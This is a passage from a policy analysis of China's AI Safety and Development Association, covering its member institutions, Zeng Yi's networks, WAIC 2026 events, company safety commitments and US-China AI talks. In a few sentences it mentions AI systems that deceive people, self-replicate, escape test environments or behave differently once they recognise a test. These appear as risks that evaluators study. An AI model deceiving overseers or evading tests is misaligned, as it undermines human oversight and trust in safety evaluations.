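Early accounts differ on which organisation is the member. DigiChina found the Institute of Automation named on the association's website on 6 February 2025. Six days later the organisers of the launch listed the "Chinese Academy of Sciences", which has more than a hundred institutes, probably as shorthand. Concordia AI named the Institute of Automation that spring, and the Tsinghua institute did the same in its own list in July 2026.

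The shorthand still makes it hard to tell what this member contributes. In March 2025, for example, researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the company Xiaohongshu proposed a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Someone who can't check an AI's answer may be able to check a critique of the answer, or failing that, a critique of the critique. In the researchers' experiments, people often found the critique easier to judge and judged it more accurately, but current AI models struggled to critique their own work this way.

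This is superalignment research, the speciality of the Beijing laboratory that the Institute of Automation leads. But Concordia AI credits only the academy in its summary, and scientists at a different institute of the academy may well have written the paper, so it would be wrong to count it as the Institute of Automation's contribution to the association.

Singer and colleagues do not list the Institute of Automation among the members with substantial experience in safety evaluation. Its clearest contribution is Zeng, whose expertise they say the association brings in from outside Tsinghua. Besides his UN work, he sat on the expert advisory panel of the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio. He can also speak more bluntly than a body that represents China. In April 2026 he and Xue Lan joined a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders, where Zeng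 said there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out a catastrophe.

The Institute of Automation's contribution is fragile because it depends so heavily on Zeng. His most recent affiliations, Beijing-AISI and Renmin University, are outside the association. If he has left the institute altogether, it has lost the only expert through whom outsiders know its role in CnAISDA. He could stay on the list as an individual, or the institute could propose a successor. Outsiders cannot tell which is more likely because the association has never explained what its experts do or how it chooses them.

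### Beijing-AISI and the networks around Zeng

Beijing-AISI does not belong to the association, although it exists for safety work. The Shanghai AI Safety Governance Laboratory, the other city-backed body in the 2024 contest, does not belong to it either. Both are still connected to it, the Shanghai body through the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Beijing-AISI through its head, Zeng, who is one of the association's experts.

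Nobody involved has given a reason. The founders may have preferred established institutions to bodies less than a year old. They may also have wanted to avoid giving Zeng's group two seats, or to keep municipal bodies out of an association that claims to represent the whole country.

The groups around Zeng overlap heavily. One World Internet Conference report lists Beijing-AISI, the Institute of Automation and the superalignment laboratory under one heading and credits a single team, including Zeng, Lu Enmeng and Fan Jinyu. The *Team* page of Zeng's ethics centre, the AI Ethics and Governance Institute, also lists Lu and Fan as research fellows from the Institute of Automation. Zhao Dongcheng, whom the page lists as an assistant professor at the Institute of Automation, is listed elsewhere as a senior research fellow at Beijing-AISI. People with two affiliations therefore bring some of Beijing-AISI's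 knowledge to the association anyway.

Beijing-AISI's absence from CnAISDA matters more for responsibility than for expertise. It appears to evaluate Chinese models, but for the city. If it found a dangerous flaw, it would have no membership obligation to tell the association. Foreigners may not recognise Beijing-AISI because some English texts call it the "Beijing Prospective Institute for AI Safety and Governance".

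Zeng has meanwhile continued to build his own networks. The largest is the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance (AIR Net), which he co-chairs with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Liu Chao Lab's *Professor Chao Liu Joins the International Research Network* (2025) reports that they launched it in Beijing in late October 2025, at a conference of the Alliance of International Science Organizations, a group of scientific bodies with ties to China's Belt and Road programme.

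Researchers join AIR Net as individuals, and several members also have a part in CnAISDA. The network's launch statement, *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025), lists 30 expert members besides the co-chairs. They include Wei Kai and Xu Wei, who are both CnAISDA experts, and Xue Lan is on the advisory board. With Zeng, that makes four of the six CnAISDA experts whom AI Frontiers names. Zhang Linghan, who served with Zeng on the UN's Advisory Body, has also joined. The list includes people from Tsinghua, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and the Institute of Automation, but gives no one's affiliation as BAAI.

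AIR Net is less international than its name suggests. Only eight of its 30 expert members are at organisations outside China, in countries such as Germany, Brazil, Russia and the United Arab Emirates. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Christoph Luetge of Munich and the philosopher Vincent Müller were already collaborating fellows of Zeng's ethics centre before the network was set up. Zeng seems to have brought his existing contacts into a more formal group and added many Chinese colleagues.

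AIR Net doesn't compete directly with CnAISDA either. Its members plan to meet regularly on selected topics and write scientific reports, and in their launch statement they ask researchers to take a "neutral, responsible, and long-term perspective". They don't claim to represent China, and they don't offer to test models. This makes AIR Net easier for a British or Brazilian scientist to join than an association that speaks for a country, but it also means a government can't get an official Chinese answer from it.

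Beijing also has its own grouping, the "Collaborative Innovation Matrix for AI Safety Governance", which officials announced at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in the city. The superalignment laboratory belongs to it, according to Liu Chao Lab. A researcher in Zeng's circle could work on AI safety in a national association, an international network and this city grouping, with many of the same colleagues in each.

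### No winner, or nobody in charge

The most common explanation, from Singer and colleagues, is that the government made the association a network to avoid having to "pick winners" among institutions that all had a claim to lead. This would let it use everyone's expertise, avoid offending anyone important and decide later who should do what. Their argument fits events in 2024, when bodies in Beijing and Shanghai were competing for national status. But it is an inference about motives, and Fu Ying said in Paris that the reason was wider participation.

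The argument also oversimplifies the outcome a little. Tsinghua has the association's address and telephone number, three of the six experts in AI Frontiers' account and the most prominent spokesperson, so it at least came close to winning. Beijing-AISI and the Shanghai AI Safety Governance Laboratory, the two bodies that cities had set up for the purpose, got no seats. The government did not publicly rank one institution above the rest or give any of them an exclusive right to test models, which may have been enough to prevent conflict among them.

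A network has advantages for technical work. Graylin and colleagues' report on WAIC 2026 describes China's safety and evaluation institutions as distributed and specialised. The Shanghai AI Laboratory can concentrate on deception and self-replication while CAICT assesses commercial products, and each keeps its own specialists. A single new institute would have had to hire those people away or duplicate their work. Different laboratories may also catch each other's mistakes if they share their methods.

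Suppose testers in London find that a popular Chinese model gives a novice usable help with a biological weapon, and they want someone in China to confirm the result quickly. They can call the number at Tsinghua, and whoever answers can pass the message to the Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT. But the association has no known power to make either of them repeat the test, and no known official is responsible for acting on the result. If nothing happens for a month, it is therefore hard to say who failed to act.

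Neither the association nor Britain's institute can order a company to withdraw a model, but the institute has a director and full-time staff who would have to explain why they had ignored a warning.

China already has plenty of people in charge. CAICT reports to the industry ministry, state bodies supervise all eight members, and other agencies regulate AI services. Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and could probably get an urgent message to an official faster than a formal procedure would. The London testers might well get help, as long as they reached the right professor and the professor chose to make the call. An emergency system shouldn't depend on that, particularly when the association's best-known experts each have several other jobs.

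The network spared the government an awkward choice, but it also left nobody clearly responsible. The association could make responsibility clearer without requiring the government to decide whether Tsinghua or the Shanghai AI Laboratory does the better research. It could appoint a director for a fixed term, rotate the post between Beijing and Shanghai, and publish a rule about which member handles which kind of warning.

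## What the association has done and how far it matches other countries' institutes

The association has organised a few events even without a director. It did little in public for five months after Paris, then ran a three-hour session on development and safety at WAIC in July 2025. According to Concordia AI, this was the association's first major publicised activity since its launch. WAIC has more than a hundred forums, but only three had special authority that year. None of the main sessions in earlier years had focused explicitly on safety. Wu Wei, Shanghai's executive vice mayor, opened the session. The speakers included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI and now warns about it.

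Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Yao and other scientists had given similar warnings for years, but Yu can act on the risk because his organisation tests models.

The association made safety more prominent at the conference, though the conference as a whole hardly changed. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance in 2025, up from 15 in 2024. According to AI Frontiers, the association's panels covered subjects such as technical verification and the risks that AI agents pose to whole systems, which were probably new to many in the audience.

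Concordia AI's list of notable participants includes Yao and Xue Lan of Tsinghua and the heads of CAICT and CCID, but nobody from BAAI or the Institute of Automation. People not on the list may also have spoken.

### What the companies promised

The session's most concrete product was a set of safety promises by Chinese companies, but the association can't take much credit for them. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the industry ministry, published the first version in December 2024, before CnAISDA launched. Seventeen companies signed it, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Singer and colleagues.

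The original six promises covered safety teams, safety testing, data security, infrastructure security, openness about models, and research on frontier safety. The version released at WAIC keeps the first five. The sixth now covers preventing risks "in frontier fields" and assessing the abuse of AI in high-risk settings. It no longer mentions agents or robots, and the drafters did not define the frontier risks. Companies also make a new seventh promise to join international discussions and share good practice.

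Accounts differ on who signed the new version. AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek, then China's best-known AI developer, was "conspicuously absent" from the second round. Concordia AI reports that five companies (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE) joined "the original group of 17", which would make 22, including DeepSeek. Both may be right, because the website that CAICT and the alliance run for the commitments may list everyone who has ever signed, while AI Frontiers may have counted only those who signed again. In that case, DeepSeek's voluntary commitment to the 2024 text still stands. Neither account gives a reason for DeepSeek's reported absence.

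AI Frontiers says that the Chinese commitments closely mirror those that companies from around the world made in Seoul in May 2024. They look weaker on one important point. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* says that the Seoul signatories had to define thresholds for intolerable risk and promise not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below them. None of the seven Chinese headings, as Concordia AI describes them, is such a promise. A company could therefore set up a safety team, test its model, get an alarming result and still release the model without obviously breaking its commitments.

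The stronger wording of the Seoul text has not achieved much by itself. Several signatories never published the safety frameworks they had promised. Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax, signed the text, the last two on the sidelines of the Paris summit. AI Frontiers found in October 2025 that none of the three had fulfilled its commitments.

It is hard to check whether companies keep the domestic promises. CAICT began collecting examples in March 2025, and the website summarises 43 common practices, but Concordia AI found the summaries too generic to show what any particular company does. The association could easily improve on this by publishing the date of each signatory's last safety test and the name of the tester.

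### New Delhi and a closed room in Shanghai

In February 2026 India hosted the next AI summit after Paris. The Chinese delegation, led by Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, was smaller than the one in Paris and made fewer speeches and announcements. IAPS contrasts this with the visibility of CnAISDA's launch a year earlier.

Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) did send people to the summit. Its vice dean, Liang Zheng, was the Chinese expert in one of the summit's working groups, and a researcher, Wang Jingyu, joined the delegation and attended an official side event on the science of frontier AI safety (I-AIIG, 2026). The institute's account does not mention CnAISDA, BAAI or the Institute of Automation. Although the institute is at the centre of the association, Liang and Wang went under the institute's name.

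This doesn't prove that the association had faded. The summit coincided with the Chinese New Year holiday, which IAPS suggests as one reason for the low profile. The hosts also cared more about using AI than about its dangers, and the governments' final declaration did not mention frontier AI. Still, the side event Wang attended was an obvious occasion for an association that says it represents China in this field.

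The association's next reported event was a closed-door evening meeting in Shanghai on 18 July 2026, during WAIC. It was about how to evaluate frontier AI, agree on standards and cooperate across borders. More than 70 people came, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, India and the Netherlands, and science officials from foreign embassies.

Yao opened the meeting, according to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. He divided the risks of frontier AI into misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", presumably the weakening of people's thinking as they rely on machines. He argued that safety testing builds trust only if the methods are open and others can reproduce the results. Xue Lan spoke on assessing countries' AI capabilities and Xu Wei on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test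 questions for comparing models. Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "maturity model" for safety. A maturity model normally grades an organisation's procedures, so it could show that a developer tests carefully, but not that its latest model is safe.

Participants also discussed whether countries could recognise each other's standards and what safety institutes are for. The meeting's title included "critical infrastructure", but the Tsinghua institute reports no discussion of power grids, hospitals or other infrastructure. All four speakers it names came from Tsinghua or the Shanghai AI Laboratory. BAAI and the Institute of Automation appear only in the list of founding members at the end of its account.

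As at the Paris launch, neither Beijing research institute had a named speaker, though some of their staff may have been in the audience. Zeng's newer institute, Beijing-AISI, was more visible because researchers associated with it took part in other workshops and policy discussions at WAIC 2026, according to Graylin and colleagues.

### Function by function

Much of the confusion about the association comes from crediting it with its members' work. The table lists the association's work and its members' work separately, alongside that of the British and American bodies. The British body's staff and budget figures come from a June 2025 study by Singer and colleagues.

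| Function | CnAISDA itself | Its members | Britain and the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | No known tests of its own | The Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and BAAI test models | Both test frontier models, for example for biological and cyber capabilities |
| Research | No team of its own; presents members' results | Benchmarks, deception, alignment | Their own research, for example on safety cases |
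| Standards | Lends its name to the company commitments and hosts discussions | CAICT drafts and promotes them | Both help to draft shared methods of evaluation |
| Exchange | Its main work | Each has its own foreign partners | Both work through the International Network |
| Staff | None of its own in October 2025 | Large research staffs with other jobs | Britain: more than 100 full-time |
| Budget | None of its own in October 2025 | Their own | Britain: £50 million a year at the start |
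| Access to models | No known right | Their own models, and others' by agreement or download | Through cooperation with companies |

The association is comparable to the British and American institutes in its work on exchange, but in testing and research only its members do comparable work. One member, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, maintains OpenCompass, a platform with hundreds of benchmarks for testing open and proprietary models. AI Frontiers reports that Jack Clark, who briefed the Security Council with Zeng in 2023, saw growing convergence between the laboratory's 2025 risk tests and American and British work, in both the risks and the methods. The laboratory would have achieved as much without the association.

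Access to models is the function that matters most for safety, and China's arrangements for it are the hardest to judge. Paul Triolo, a contributor to Graylin and colleagues' report, finds little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory can demand to see a company's model before release, or that the laboratory's findings affect regulators' decisions. The laboratory also builds models that compete with the ones it tests. Triolo concludes that China has much of the technical skill for an independent national evaluator but has not given any institution the job.

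Britain's institute has no such power either, but examining models is its job. A developer that wants the government to examine a model knows where to go, and a refusal would be noticeable. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to carry out safety assessments, but Singer and colleagues say these focus mainly on politically sensitive content. A model could pass one of these assessments and still be very good at finding ways to break into a bank.

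Testers anywhere can examine the many Chinese models that are free to download, but only after release. Graylin and colleagues cite press reports from July 2026 that Beijing was considering limits on foreigners' access to the most capable Chinese models. If Beijing imposes them, foreign testers will need a Chinese partner much more than they do now.

Canada, France and India make a fairer comparison because they also divided the work among existing organisations. But Singer and colleagues note that neither France nor India mentioned the difficulty of controlling advanced AI when it announced its institute, whereas CnAISDA has made catastrophic risk a central theme. CnAISDA's declared purpose is closer to the original British institute's than France's or India's is.

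The other difference is authority. The French and Indian governments announced their countries' institutes, while CnAISDA's members announced it themselves, and an official confirmed the Chinese government's support only five months later. The French arrangement may be as loose as the Chinese one in practice, but a foreign partner knows it is dealing with the French government.

### Still outside the International Network

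China has not joined the International Network since the network changed its name. The members agreed on the change in San Diego in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain became coordinator at the same time. The members are still the ten founders, as they were when the network met in Seoul in July 2026 (UK AISI, 2026). The British announcement mentions no Chinese application and no plan to invite China.

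India has an institute and isn't on the list either, so CnAISDA's founders could not have expected a seat just for creating an institute.

The new name should in principle make it easier for China to take part. Measurement is less political than safety, and a Chinese evaluator could help settle how many times to repeat a test or how to tell whether a model has already seen the questions. The Shanghai meeting in July 2026 covered subjects close to the network's own. Adam Beaumont, the interim director of Britain's institute, said of advanced AI systems that "our approach to evaluating them has to be global too". That seems hard to achieve without China, which produces most of the leading open models.

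Politics is still an obstacle to China getting a vote on the network's methods. The American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its parent agency, NIST (2026), says that CAISI will use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests". An American administration with that goal has little reason to offer China a vote.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

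The most important Chinese exchange on AI safety in autumn 2026 took place through a different channel, trade talks with the United States. Al Jazeera's *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, met in New York on 20 September to discuss trade, AI and critical minerals. China's commerce ministry said afterwards that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

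Days later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Beijing calls the dialogue the "China-US AI Dialogue", though the White House prefers "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The next exchange was due in November, when Trump travelled to Shenzhen for a regional summit. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models.

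None of these accounts mentions CnAISDA. The known participants are senior economic officials, and the governments have not said who will staff the warning channel, what counts as a serious incident or what either side should do after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). So the association has no public role in the talks. It could be involved privately, but this is speculation based on Xue Lan's position as an adviser to the State Council and the unofficial dialogues that Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua has long held with American think tanks.

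The talks may still create work for its members. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested in October that American and Chinese experts could compare notes on how to build test environments that an AI system can't escape, and how to test systems that behave differently once they recognise a test. Treasury officials can't do this themselves and would need people from somewhere like the Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), which reports Sheehan's suggestion, also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks the official channel matters because a dialogue needs "that kind of green light from the top in China". In June 2025, Singer and colleagues saw minimal American interest in dealing with CnAISDA, and Washington can now discuss the same dangers without going through the association.

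### An organisation of 29 states

On 16 July 2026, two days before the association's meeting in Shanghai, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is headquartered in the same city. Premier Li Qiang had proposed such a body at WAIC the year before. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), and Guterres attended the signing. No major Western democracy joined.

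WAICO and CnAISDA have little in common, though they are easy to mix up in translation. WAICO's members are governments, and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, signed for China. CnAISDA's members are eight Chinese institutions, and foreign governments can talk to it but not join. WAICO is mainly about access to AI. At WAIC that week, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and promised 30 countries an AI system for severe-weather warnings. An Ethiopian ministry that wants training and cheap computing power would turn to WAICO, while a Singaporean tester who wants to compare results on biological weapons would have more use for CnAISDA, or more likely for one of its members.

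Analysts disagree on whether WAICO competes with the United Nations. Alvin Wang Graylin thinks Beijing intends it as a rival place to set standards, but that its training and computing programme complements what the UN wants to do. He recommends that Western countries take part as observers. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of reactions to WAIC 2026, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls WAICO a bid to compete with the United States and to bring poorer countries onto Chinese technology. She won't believe it is gaining real traction until a broader range of countries joins. Both may be judging too early, since WAICO had not begun substantive work when they wrote.

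WAICO could eventually affect AI safety too, if its members adopt common tests for the systems they buy. Chinese evaluators would then be able to present their methods to at least 29 governments, whatever happens in the International Network. However, neither Graylin nor Schaefer mentions a role for CnAISDA in WAICO.

### A contact point or a front

Some analysts see the association as a useful contact point and a sign that influential people in China take catastrophic risk seriously. A more sceptical reading is that it gives China a voice abroad and changes little at home. The two readings are compatible, and Singer and colleagues supply evidence for both. (Elmgren, Singer and Guest also wrote the AI Frontiers article and based it largely on their earlier study, so the two shouldn't count as independent witnesses.)

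The association is probably somewhat useful as a contact point. Singer and colleagues argue that even if it adds no new capacity, foreigners benefit from having one clear place to turn. People from at least six countries' delegations attended a meeting in July 2026. But attending a meeting commits nobody to anything, and the one known case of joint testing, between Singapore and BAAI, did not need the association. After almost two years, the association has brought people together to talk about testing but has not published a joint test.

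There is also good evidence that the people behind the association are worried. Yao, Xue and Fu signed a statement at a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Shanghai in July 2025, warning that future systems may deceive people and escape their control. Yao, Xue and Zeng had voiced such fears well before 2025. MIRI lists the association among promising signs from China, but MIRI set out to collect statements in favour of coordination, so its list doesn't show how common the opposite view is. The association shows that the government was willing to give worried scientists a platform, but not that it shares their worries. Singer and colleagues think the government probably supports the association mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions.

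Observers disagree about domestic effect, and the evidence has changed since 2025. Graylin's impression from WAIC 2026 was that Chinese laboratories treat safety as compliance, that regulators use the word mainly to mean control of information, and that few developers think much about losing control of AI. Triolo attended the same conference and concluded that China's safety community "should now be taken seriously". They met different people, with Graylin relying on developers and contacts close to the regulators and Triolo writing mostly about the safety institutions. Both could be right, since China's safety researchers may have improved over the past year while its developers still ignore them.

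Xi told the conference that countries must keep improving measures to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI, though she doubts that he means the same thing by "loss of control" as AI safety researchers do. Officials outside the association have also become more explicit. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the second version of China's AI safety framework warns that AI systems could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it discusses losing control over advanced AI. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for the swift creation of a system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

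These statements are good evidence that Chinese leaders care about AI safety, but they don't show that CnAISDA matters. Singer and colleagues suggested in 2025 that its experts might be influencing Xi's thinking. But Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI that April, is a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which does not belong to the association. A simpler explanation for the leaders' concern, from Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, is that Chinese models have nearly caught up, so the risks of the most advanced systems are now China's problem too. Chinese models would have caught up even if the association had never been founded.

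The company promises appear to be the only domestic measure that carries the association's name, and CAICT and its alliance had already launched them. Schaefer expects Beijing to step up testing of models' capabilities before release. If it does, someone will have to run the tests, decide what counts as a failure and tell a company to delay a release. The government could give the association a part in that work or simply turn to CAICT.
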